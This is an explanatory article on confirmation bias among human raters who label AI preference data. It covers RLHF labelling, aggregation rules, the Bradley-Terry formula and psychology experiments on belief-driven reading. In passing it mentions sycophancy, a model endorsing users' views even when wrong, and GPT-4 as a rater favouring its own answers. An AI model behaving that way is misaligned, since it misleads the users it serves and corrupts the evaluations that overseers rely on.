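# Confirmation bias among human raters of AI preference data

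## How preference labels are made and what confirmation bias means

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human judgments. A rater, also called an annotator or labeler, reads two AI answers to the same prompt and records which is better. That record is a preference label. The developer uses many thousands of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer, then adjusts the language model to write answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

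Raters often disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's early assistant model InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that two of their raters chose differently on more than a quarter of comparisons. One explanation is confirmation bias, in which raters interpret answers in light of their existing beliefs and give higher marks to the one that agrees with them. Another is that most of the disagreement comes from mistakes and from raters who have no settled opinion on the question. Raters may also legitimately want different things from an answer. The share of disagreement due to each cause affects what a reward model learns from the labels and whether a developer should want it to learn that.

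### From prompt to label

Developers use preference labels mainly for tasks where no machine can check the answer. One letter of condolence can be better than another, for example, but neither is correct in the way a sum is. The two dominant kinds of feedback for such tasks are preferences and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader marks an answer against, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). The practical argument for preferences is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF.

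Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a simple example from PRISM, a public data set of human feedback on many models. Someone asked if the model knew who South Africa's president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 said the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

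Every label begins with a prompt. Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page, but raters wrote prompts for the very first models, which had no such customers yet. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a data set from the chipmaker Nvidia that takes its prompts from two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. In both projects, the rater usually judges answers to a stranger's question and has to guess what the stranger meant.

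In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers write a message, choose between two answers, and carry on the conversation from there. This is author-coupled labelling, in which the person who asks also judges. It makes long conversations practical because nobody has to wait for a second person to choose. But a rater who has put an opinion into the question may reward the answer that agrees with it. Lambert therefore lists as an open question whether separating the two roles would reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse the user's view even when it is wrong.

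Models write the answers that raters compare. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and took the two answers in each pair from different models. Developers training a particular model generally prefer to use answers from that model or its close relatives, so that the labels cover its typical phrasing. Both answers in a pair may be wrong, in which case the label records only that one was less wrong than the other.

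Raters then receive instructions, which differ a great deal between projects. OpenAI's ran to pages. In the final evaluations, raters used the published excerpt to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, each of which it explains with examples. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for instance, a truthful answer rejects the premise, while an answer that calls the matter unclear is misleading. For close calls, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. They put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

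Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told the workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and noticed that they often preferred answers containing dead web links. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) went further and told its 3,603 raters in five countries to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences".

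*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares raters to judges who must apply broad, conflicting principles, and argues that raters have too much latitude and that it is mostly unexamined. In its example, a tired user asks for health advice, and the best answer depends on whether the rater puts accuracy, referral to a doctor or reassurance first. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that a rater told to check for harmlessness may apply company policy, a personal sense of harm or the standards of the community, and OpenAI's wording does not settle which. Two raters can therefore disagree without either being biased, because they are answering different questions.

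### What happens to the label afterwards

Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, because more would have cost too much. With a single label per pair, it is impossible to tell whether a second rater would have agreed. Other data sets use several raters. MultiPref, one of the two data sets that *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines, has four per pair, and Nvidia's HelpSteer series has three to five.

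Researchers then combine several raters' scores into one label. Wang and colleagues asked raters to score each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They discarded any pair that even one rater had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores that agreed most closely, dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and rounded the average to a whole number. Suppose five raters give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3. This method drops the −1 and −3 and averages the rest to 1.67. The data set then records a 2, meaning the second answer is better, although two of the five raters preferred the first answer, one of them strongly.

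The rule is reasonable because a stray −3 may come from someone who misread the scale. But it also removes the labels of a minority who read the pair differently on principle, and it is impossible to tell these cases apart from the score alone. Pairs with an average score of zero stay in the published data, but Nvidia's researchers leave them out when they train reward models. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal, regardless of strength. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties. According to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which accompanies the textbook, almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected".

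By this point a label consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. It usually no longer includes the rater's identity, and in most cases the rater's beliefs were never recorded. OpenAI sent its contractors a voluntary survey, which 19 of them returned. It covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics, religion or views about the topics in the prompts. Because it was anonymous, nobody could have matched the replies to labels. Yet Ouyang and colleagues warned that raters' beliefs and personal histories may affect their value judgments. To test that, a researcher needs to know who gave each label and what that person believed, and standard data sets seldom include both.

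### The Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model turns comparisons into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's.

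The difference between two answers' scores is the reward gap. If the gap is 1, the formula predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, because σ(1) is about 0.73. Conversely, if A wins 73 comparisons out of 100, the gap is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score changes none of the predicted probabilities, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

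Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

loss = − log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ),

averaged over all pairs. It is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. With 73 labels for A and 27 for B, a gap of 0 gives an average loss of 0.69, and a gap of 1 brings it down to 0.58. A gap of 3 pushes it up to 0.86, because the model now pays heavily for each of the 27 labels that went the other way. So training settles near 1.

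In practice, a hundred people rarely judge the same pair. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It scores answers by features that recur across thousands of pairs, such as length, tone or the presence of a warning. Fitting the simplest version, a linear model, amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between the two answers. A feature that correlates with winning gets a positive weight, whatever the reason for the correlation.

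The formula includes the prompt and the two answers but has no term for the rater. A 73% win rate therefore gives a gap of 1 whether every rater picks A about three times in four, or 73 of 100 raters always pick A and the other 27 never do.

### Human labels in 2026

Human raters no longer supply all of this data. For mathematics or code, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. The same method works for instructions that software can verify, such as writing only in lower-case letters. AI models also act as raters, at much lower cost. Coyne describes early studies in which labels from a model did as well as or better than human labels on benchmarks. In one version, constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model applies them. But AI raters have biases too. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled two widely used 2023 data sets, tends to prefer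 its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it.

People are still involved in the process. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, says the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though these companies had the strongest models available to do the work. Ordinary users also contribute author-coupled labels, potentially on a vast scale. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers side by side and asks which is better, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using this "comparison mode" as a source of training labels, with a method for filtering out careless ones.

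Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The companies' own documents are brief. Anthropic's paragraph on crowd workers gives neither their number nor their instructions. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" without specifying who or what expressed the preferences. Anthropic's transparency page (2026) mentions user data and synthetic data in the training data of three newer models, but not raters. For the older Claude 4 models, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as naming "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its sources. Companies normally keep rater instructions private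 too. OpenAI published the InstructGPT instructions and later took them down, but a copy survives because Lambert recovered it.

Nearly everything outsiders know about raters comes from data sets that companies and academics chose to release, several of them years old. Outsiders can only infer whether raters at the leading companies behave the same way.

### What confirmation bias is

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It can affect which evidence people look for, how they interpret it and what they remember, and each of these can occur without the others. Someone convinced that coffee damages the heart may search only for articles on its dangers. They may look for flaws in the methods of a study that found no harm, having accepted an equally weak study that found harm without checking its methods. Months later,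 they may remember the study that found harm and forget the one that did not.

Raters have little room to search selectively for evidence, because both answers appear on the screen together and the job is to read both. Selective recall has little time to affect a judgment made within minutes. That leaves interpretation, which is most of what a rater does. The other forms can still occur. Raters for HelpSteer3 could look things up selectively on the internet, and in author-coupled labelling the rater chooses the question. Raters' background knowledge has also been shaped by years of selective attention and recall.

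The relevant part of confirmation bias here is belief-driven reading, which means judging the same text differently depending on whether it fits one's beliefs. For example, a rater might compare two equally careful answers on whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, one leaning towards yes and the other towards no. A rater who already thinks yes finds the first answer clear and well supported and the second evasive, while a rater who thinks no reports the reverse. Both have followed the instruction to pick the more truthful answer, and neither is aware that their beliefs influenced the choice.

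Raters have to rely on their own beliefs to judge whether an answer is true. The rater who rejected "Jacob Zuma" did so because the answer clashed with a belief about who was president, which is what a rater instructed to reward truthfulness should do. Relying on a belief becomes a problem when the belief is wrong or seriously contested, or when it affects judgments of unrelated qualities, so that an unwelcome answer also seems badly written.

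### Random error, stable patterns and shared tilt

Labels vary for reasons other than belief, and a village baking contest can illustrate most of them. A judge who unknowingly tastes the same cake twice may give it 7 and then 8. This is random error, meaning variation that neither the judge's identity nor the cake predicts. Another judge dislikes coconut and marks down every coconut cake, every year. This is a stable rater pattern, a repeatable departure from the other raters on certain kinds of item. If thick icing sways nearly all the judges, the iced cakes score higher than they deserve because of a shared tilt, a departure in the same direction by most raters.

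For a pair of AI answers the parts add up roughly like this:

a rater's leaning towards A = A's advantage in quality + shared tilt + that rater's stable pattern + random error.

Averaging over several raters reduces some of these parts more than others. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so four raters halve it. Stable patterns cancel only if the pool contains opposite ones in suitable proportions, which depends on whom the company hired. A shared tilt stays the same size no matter how many raters with that tilt are added. The Bradley-Terry formula treats all disagreement about a pair as random error. Its estimate of the reward gap combines the difference in quality with the shared tilt, and labels alone are not enough to separate the two.

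Confirmation bias can appear in either of the systematic parts. It gives raters with opposed beliefs stable patterns that conflict, but it shifts the labels of raters who share a belief in the same direction, so it doesn't show up as disagreement between them. A stable pattern isn't enough to establish confirmation bias, because a rater who always picks the shorter answer may just be in a hurry.

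People often ask whether disagreement among raters is "noise" or "signal", but both words have two senses. Signal can mean whatever helps a model predict further labels, or whatever carries information about which answer is better. A slip of the mouse is noise in both senses. A general preference for long answers is easy for a model to learn but carries little information about quality. Other labels are informative about quality but hard to learn from, partly because they may be filtered out. If one of five raters is a pharmacist and spots a dangerous dose that the others missed, her label is the most informative of the five, but a rule that keeps only the three closest scores may well delete it.

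What counts as information about quality depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who supply evidence and raters who have some authority as representatives of the public. If raters stand in for the designers, a dissenting label is an error about what the designers want. If their job is to show what the public prefers, a 60–40 split is the finding, and recording only the majority's choice loses it. A developer can fairly easily establish that a reward model predicts fresh labels from the same raters, which shows that the labels contain a pattern. The developer needs evidence from outside the labels to tell whether that pattern has anything to do with better answers.

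## The case that raters read answers through what they already believe

The best evidence that people's beliefs affect how they judge material comes from psychology experiments dating back to the 1950s. Psychologists asked people to judge a film, a study or a short argument, which is close to what a rater does. People with opposed beliefs have repeatedly judged the same material differently.

### Two audiences for one film

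In November 1951 Dartmouth College's football team lost a rough game at Princeton. Princeton's star left with a broken nose and a Dartmouth player with a broken leg. The referees penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, and each college's student newspaper blamed the other side. For *They Saw a Game*, Hastorf and Cantril (1954) showed the same film of the game to 48 Dartmouth and 49 Princeton students, who marked every infraction they noticed as they watched.

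The Princeton students saw the Dartmouth team commit 9.8 infractions on average, while the Dartmouth students saw 4.3. The two groups almost agreed on Princeton's infractions, at 4.2 and 4.4, so a general tendency among Princeton students to mark more infractions doesn't explain the gap. Princeton students rated about two Dartmouth infractions "flagrant" for each one they rated "mild", while Dartmouth students split their own team's infractions about evenly. One Dartmouth alumnus who watched the film couldn't find the infractions he had heard about, assumed that part of the film had been cut, and wired to ask for it.

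The study has obvious weaknesses. The students were not randomly assigned to their colleges, and they had heard rival accounts of the game before they saw the film. There was also no neutral count of fouls, so we can't tell whether the Princeton students saw too many or the Dartmouth students too few. Still, the study shows that a disagreement can begin with which faults people notice, before they weigh any of them.

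### The same study with the opposite result

A better test keeps the material the same and changes only its conclusion. Lord, Ross and Lepper did this with the death penalty in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding the opposite. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither side's evidence had the better method overall.

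The students read the result first, then the details of the method, some criticisms and the replies to them. They rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to +8. The averages were:

| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding that it deters murder | +1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study finding the opposite | −1.6 | −0.3 |

The opponents had a low opinion of both studies, especially the one that contradicted them. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Lord and colleagues called this "biased assimilation", meaning that people accept agreeable evidence at face value but examine disagreeable evidence critically.

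The original study sampled only 48 students at one university, but its result has been replicated. Guess and Coppock (2020) gave nearly identical materials to 118 people online in 2014. Supporters rated the quality of the study that backed their view 3.2 points higher than that of the other study, compared with 3.1 points in the original. Opponents rated the study that backed their view 2.8 points higher, compared with 1.8.

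### Why unwelcome arguments look weaker

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed that reading an argument automatically brings related material to mind, including the reader's own view. In their model, the reader judges the argument straight away if it fits that view, but otherwise first searches memory for something that would undermine it. The reader then weighs what the search turned up against the argument, together with any fair considerations. The model doesn't explicitly include motive, but Edwards and Smith allowed that a wish to undermine the argument might set off the search, and left open how much such wishes matter.

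To test this, they recruited 54 University of Michigan undergraduates whose opinions they had surveyed about a month earlier. The students read 14 one-line arguments, one for and one against each of seven positions. For example, the argument against the death penalty was that it risks condemning innocent people, so states should abolish it, while the argument in favor was that execution guarantees the person will never commit another crime. They instructed the students to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, and warned them, partly in capitals, that this was different from whether they agreed with it.

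On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated the unwelcome argument about half as strong as the welcome one. They also spent longer reading it. When Edwards and Smith later gave them three minutes to write down their thoughts on a conclusion, those who disagreed with it wrote mostly refutations, in several cases two or three times as many as supporting points. This suggests that biased readers aren't necessarily lazy, since these students read the argument they disliked more closely to find fault with it.

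On the remaining two issues, executing minors and checking drivers' blood alcohol, the difference in ratings was negligible, so strong views on a controversial subject evidently do not always bias ratings. The effect also appeared among students with moderate opinions. Their opinions and ratings correlated in the expected direction for all 14 arguments, although only a few of those correlations were statistically significant.

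Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found much the same with arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Participants argued against the points they disliked and left the ones they liked unchallenged, even though the researchers had told them to be even-handed. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they chose sources likely to agree with them. This result is relevant to raters who are allowed to look things up, because they also choose their sources.

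### How large the effect is

The classic experiments exaggerate the size of this bias. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments, with 18,815 participants in total. Each experiment used two versions of its material that were as alike as possible, except that one suited the participant's politics and the other did not. Participants judged the material itself, such as the quality of a study or the merit of a policy. Ditto and colleagues excluded experiments that asked only for a general opinion on the issue.

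The average correlation between the material's political fit and its rating was 0.245, or about half a standard deviation between the ratings of welcome and unwelcome material. If ratings follow a bell curve and AI answers behave like the materials in these experiments, a rater comparing two equally good answers would prefer the one they agree with about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased rater. A reward model trained only on labels like these would give the agreeable answer a reward about 0.57 higher than the other, despite their equal quality. This conversion is rough, but a bias of that size would decide many close comparisons and still be too small to make a plainly worse answer win.

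The effect also varies widely. Ditto and colleagues estimated that its true size in a new experiment of this kind could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.486, or 50% to 78% on the same conversion. The 1979 death-penalty study found the second-largest effect of the 51, at 0.643. Published experiments averaged 0.266 and unpublished ones 0.139, which is a reason to suspect that the true average is somewhat lower than the headline figure, although a standard statistical check found no sign that small studies with weak results were missing.

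AI answers carry no party label, so the most relevant experiments are the 24 that changed what the material said rather than who endorsed it. Their average bias was 0.236, about the same as in the rest. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were about equally biased, so a developer has no reason, on this evidence, to think that hiring raters from one side of politics would avoid the problem. But all the participants were American and all the topics were political, so applying these figures to a rater in Nairobi judging an answer about diet is a guess.

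### From a belief to a label

Raters' beliefs can affect their preference labels in several ways. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Does immigration lower wages?" Answer A says yes, for low-paid workers, and describes a city where wages fell after many people arrived at once. Answer B says there is little effect, because immigrants also spend money and so create jobs, and adds that most economists agree. Answer A generalises from one city and doesn't give the size of the effect. Answer B gives no source for its claim about economists and doesn't specify which workers it means. Suppose a careful reader with no view on immigration would rate the two answers equally.

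Two raters compare them. Ruth believes that immigration lowers wages, and Daniel believes that it doesn't.

Ruth and Daniel first have to decide what the user meant, since the question doesn't specify whose wages or over what period. Ruth thinks of a roofer's pay next spring, while Daniel thinks of wages across the whole workforce over ten years. Both readings are sensible, but answer A is better for Ruth's and answer B is better for Daniel's. Their labels will not show which reading each of them used.

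Next they look for faults. When Daniel reaches the sentence about the single city, he immediately wonders what else was happening there that year. Ruth reads the same sentence, finds that it matches what she already thought, and goes on to B, where she stops at "most economists agree" and asks which ones. Both raters are searching for objections, as Edwards and Smith described, but in different answers.

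If the project allows raters to look things up, they check the claims they doubt, because nobody has time to verify every sentence. Ruth searches for surveys of economists and Daniel searches for the city. Each may well find a real error. A supervisor could confirm every reason Ruth wrote down and still miss the bias, which lies in the claims she never checked.

Finally, they judge how serious each fault is. Even if both spot every fault, Ruth can see the single city as limited but concrete evidence and the missing source as a bluff, while Daniel can see the single city as a basic mistake and the missing source as a slip in a short answer. The football fans did something similar when they sorted fouls into mild and flagrant.

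Small differences in attention are enough to reverse the result. Suppose each answer has four equally serious faults, and a rater notices each fault a quarter of the time on an ordinary reading and half the time on a suspicious one. Ruth, who is suspicious of B, would find on average one fault in A and two in B, while Daniel, who is suspicious of A, would find two in A and one in B. On Nvidia's scale from −3 to +3, she would record about −1, a slight preference for A, and he would record about +1, a slight preference for B.

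Whether Ruth's bias reaches the training data depends on how the project collects and filters ratings. If she is the only rater, as in most of the InstructGPT comparisons, A becomes the chosen answer and B the rejected one, with no disagreement recorded. If three people rate the pair and two of them think like Ruth, the scores are −1, −1 and +1. Their average, −0.33, rounds to zero under the rule Wang and colleagues used, and Nvidia's researchers leave such pairs out of reward-model training.

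Confirmation bias starts earlier when the rater also wrote the prompt, because the question may already assume what the rater believes. Ruth might ask, "How much has immigration cut wages for builders?" An answer that disputes the premise is then at a disadvantage both because it contradicts her opinion and because it doesn't answer the question as she asked it.

### When distrust is reasonable

Critics reply that Ruth and Daniel may be doing nothing wrong. If a stranger tells you that Paris is the capital of Spain, you are right to think less of the stranger. In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) re-examined the classic studies by asking whether people revise their beliefs according to Bayes' rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a probability. In *Beyond the Running Tally*, a study of partisanship, Bartels (2002) calls their essay a direct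 challenge to the traditional view that party loyalty acts as a "perceptual screen".

A small calculation shows why a biased-looking rating can be rational. Imagine that half of all AI answers about immigration are careful and half are careless. A careful answer states the truth nine times out of ten, and a careless one is right half the time. Now an answer says that immigration lowers wages. A reader who gave that claim a probability of p beforehand should judge the answer to be careful with probability

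P(careful) = c / (c + 0.5), where c = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

Ruth puts p at 90%, so c is 0.82 and she should put the probability that the answer is careful at 62%. Daniel puts p at 10%, so c is 0.18 and he should put that probability at 26%. Both started at 50% and reasoned correctly from the same text, but they ended with very different opinions of the answer's quality.

Rational people can even move further apart on the main question. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* that this can happen when people have different background beliefs about how the evidence arose. For instance, if a regulator clears a company of fraud, someone who thinks the regulator is independent will be reassured, while someone who suspects that guilty companies bribe regulators may take the decision as a sign of guilt.

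Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* that researchers can randomly assign which version of a text someone reads, but not what that person already believes. Democrats and Republicans differ in what they would like to be true and in what they have read, heard and concluded over the years. If they rate the same study differently, either difference could be the cause.

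Ditto and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out such explanations, but argue that close matching makes them less plausible, especially when people rate the quality of the material and not its conclusion. Edwards and Smith's experiment is harder for critics to explain, because the students had to judge only whether a conclusion followed from a premise, which doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true. Critics could reply that how far a premise supports a conclusion depends on what else one knows, and that opponents of a position tend to know more objections to it. But it is hard to explain a drop of about half, after an explicit warning, in this way.

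Much of this dispute doesn't matter for preference data, because both sides accept that people read through their beliefs, and the dispute is about whether doing so is irrational. Ruth's label will follow her opinion whether she reached it by wishful thinking or by years of careful study, and a reward model is trained on the label without any record of how she reached it. The critics' argument does matter for whether the label is evidence of which answer is better. A well-founded belief improves the label, as it did for the rater who rejected "Jacob Zuma". But on immigration and wages, two conscientious people can hold opposite beliefs, and if they have the same question in mind, at least one of them is rewarding the wrong answer.

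The rational defence covers qualities that a rater has to infer, such as whether the writer checked the facts, but it is much harder to extend to qualities the rater can see directly. If Daniel marks answer A down for clumsy sentences and Ruth finds the same sentences clear, no calculation about reliability justifies the difference.

### Differing verdicts without growing further apart

Lord and colleagues also reported a more famous result, that mixed evidence apparently made the two sides disagree more. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents said they had become less favourable.

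Later studies have given this finding less support. The students had estimated how much their own views changed, which people judge poorly. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, with polarisation in the changes that people reported. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the reading has found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation occurs but is infrequent. Taber and Lodge, however, found that attitudes became stronger, especially among people who already held the firmest views.

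The original design had another flaw. Everyone read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no group that had read something else to compare them with. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, the paper that contains their replication, supplied the missing comparisons in three experiments. They gave 2,122 Americans invented research for or against gun control, or none at all, within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando. They showed 1,169 people pairs of videos about the minimum wage. In the third experiment 686 people read pairs of death-penalty studies that agreed, disagreed or found nothing. (The last two counts come from the *Errata* to the published article, which leave its conclusions unchanged.)

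People generally moved towards the evidence, including those who started out against it. Of 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who watched two videos against it named a minimum wage about $1.70 an hour lower than supporters who watched one video from each side. Seeing two studies that found deterrence, rather than two that found the opposite, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents. The gun-control material had little effect on anyone. As Guess and Coppock point out, these averages don't rule out that a few individuals moved the other way.

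People's willingness to accept evidence they dislike doesn't rule out the belief-driven account. The same two researchers found in their replication that supporters and opponents rated the studies just as differently as the Stanford students had in the 1979 study. People can dislike a piece of evidence and still be moved by it. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, gives the example of an uncle who argues for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. His niece or nephew is furious with him but still ends the evening slightly more willing to spend money on border security.

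The calculation about careful and careless answers produces the same pattern. Daniel concludes that the answer is probably careless and would mark it down, yet the probability he gives to its claim should rise from 10% to 21%.

People with opposed beliefs evaluate the same text differently, a finding that has replicated well. It bears on preference labels because raters record what they think of an answer, not whether it changed their minds. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), an article in *Political Psychology*, still treats the effect as well established. The failure to replicate the "backfire effect" is not a reason to reject belief-driven reading, because that effect concerns how people's beliefs change after they read evidence, not how they evaluate it.

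### Considering the opposite

If belief affects what people notice, the right instruction might change what they notice. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the death-penalty experiment and told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, as they went along, whether they would have given the same rating if exactly the same study had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the bias more than the first. A second experiment, in which people tested their impressions of someone's personality, gave a similar result.

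This fits the proposed mechanism. A reader who thinks an argument is sound has no reason to look for objections. Imagining the opposite result gives them one, but being told to be fair doesn't, because they already feel fair. It also fits other studies in which gentler instructions failed. Taber and Lodge asked participants to be even-handed, and Edwards and Smith warned theirs not to confuse an argument's strength with their agreement with it, but both studies still found large effects. Rater guidelines that ask people to be truthful and objective therefore probably offer little protection. Telling raters to rely on their own opinions, as *Cultivating Pluralism* did, may well strengthen the effect, although that project wanted to collect opinions.

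A developer could also use the technique in an experiment, by asking a random half of its raters, before they choose, to imagine each answer reaching the opposite conclusion with the same quality of argument. If those raters then agreed with one another more often than the other half did on contested questions, but not on other prompts, belief would be a likely cause of the original disagreement. The technique would be a poor rule for everyday rating, however, because raters should use what they know about factual matters, such as who the president of South Africa is.

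### What this account predicts for preference data

If belief-driven reading is an important source of disagreement, raters' beliefs should predict their labels. Knowing Ruth's opinion of immigration should help a researcher guess how she will judge a new pair of answers, and raters who share her opinion should agree with her more often than with Daniel. The most direct test would copy the 1979 design. A researcher would write two answers of matched quality, swap their conclusions for half of the raters, and check whether preferences followed the conclusions. Experiments on death-penalty studies can't settle whether people rate AI answers according to their beliefs.

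The disagreement should also repeat. If Ruth sees the same pair again a month later, she should usually make the same choice, and she should lean the same way on other questions about immigration and wages. A careless slip would be equally likely to go either way the second time. Her preference should also reverse when the answers' conclusions are reversed, whereas a fixed preference for short answers would stay the same. The account doesn't require Ruth to be equally biased about nuclear power or vaccines, because proneness to bias may not be a general trait.

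Finally, the pattern should appear only where the answers bear on something raters believe. It should be strong for some political, moral and medical questions, and absent when the task is to shorten an email or rename the variables in a program. The two exceptions in Edwards and Smith's experiment indicate that it need not appear on every contested question. It should change the most labels when two answers are close in quality, but so should random error, so a high rate of disagreement on close pairs doesn't identify the cause. The share of prompts that touch a belief limits how much this account can explain. If raters disagree about as often over shortened emails as over immigration, most of their disagreement must have another cause.

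## The case that most disagreement is error or unsettled opinion

Developers usually treat disagreement between raters as error, whether it is over a shortened email or immigration. Raters misread sentences, click on the wrong side and lose concentration late in a shift, and many pairs of responses are so close that either choice is reasonable. On this view, raters share an underlying preference that enough labels will recover. Hardly anyone argues for this at length, but developers assume it whenever they average several raters' scores or train one reward model on everyone's labels. A more radical view is that many labels record no settled preference at all, in which case averaging would have no preference to recover.

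### Why random error does limited damage

Suppose that 90% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B if nobody made mistakes, and that raters then flip a fraction f of their labels at random. A's share of the labels becomes

0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × f.

If f is 20%, the share falls to 74%, and the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model falls from about 2.2 to about 1.05. That is a large loss, but A still scores higher until f reaches 50%. Near-ties are even less of a problem. If raters split evenly because the answers are equally good, the correct gap is zero.

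Measuring how raters split on a single pair takes many labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that when the true share of raters preferring one response is between 30% and 70%, a developer needs 28 to 97 labels to estimate it within 10 percentage points, depending on the share and the desired confidence level. They call that workload unacceptable. A reward model avoids this problem by pooling thousands of pairs, so mistakes on one pair can cancel mistakes on another.

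There is good evidence that this pooling works. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, people compared different ways of placing an ad. The researchers repeatedly split these judgments into random halves and estimated preferences separately from each. The two sets of estimates matched almost perfectly, with a reliability (where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.975 when the ads carried a label and 0.966 when they didn't. OpenAI ran a harder test on its InstructGPT raters, dividing them into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 69.6% of the left-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had trained on.

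Neither result rules out lasting disagreement between individuals. If a pool contains many people like Ruth and many like Daniel, random halves will hold similar numbers of each, so the halves will agree despite the constant disagreement between Ruth and Daniel. A bias that raters share would also appear equally in both halves, so high reliability is not evidence that the pooled ratings favour better answers.

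### Agreement rates and noise estimates

The best-known agreement rates date from 2022. The raters who produced OpenAI's training data for InstructGPT agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate set of raters, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test and who produced none of the training data, agreed on 77.3%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of some 320 pairs from the company's helpful-harmless data (HH-RLHF). The two companies' figures aren't really comparable, because Anthropic's crowdworkers had written the prompts and knew what they meant, while the researchers had to guess.

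An agreement rate of 72.6% could arise in different ways. Perhaps all raters prefer the same answer in each pair but pick the other by mistake 16% of the time. A majority of five raters would then find the preferred answer on about 97% of pairs. Perhaps raters always agree on 45% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Or perhaps 84% of raters firmly prefer one answer and 16% firmly prefer the other. All three cases give the same agreement rate, but only the third would produce the same labels if everyone were asked again.

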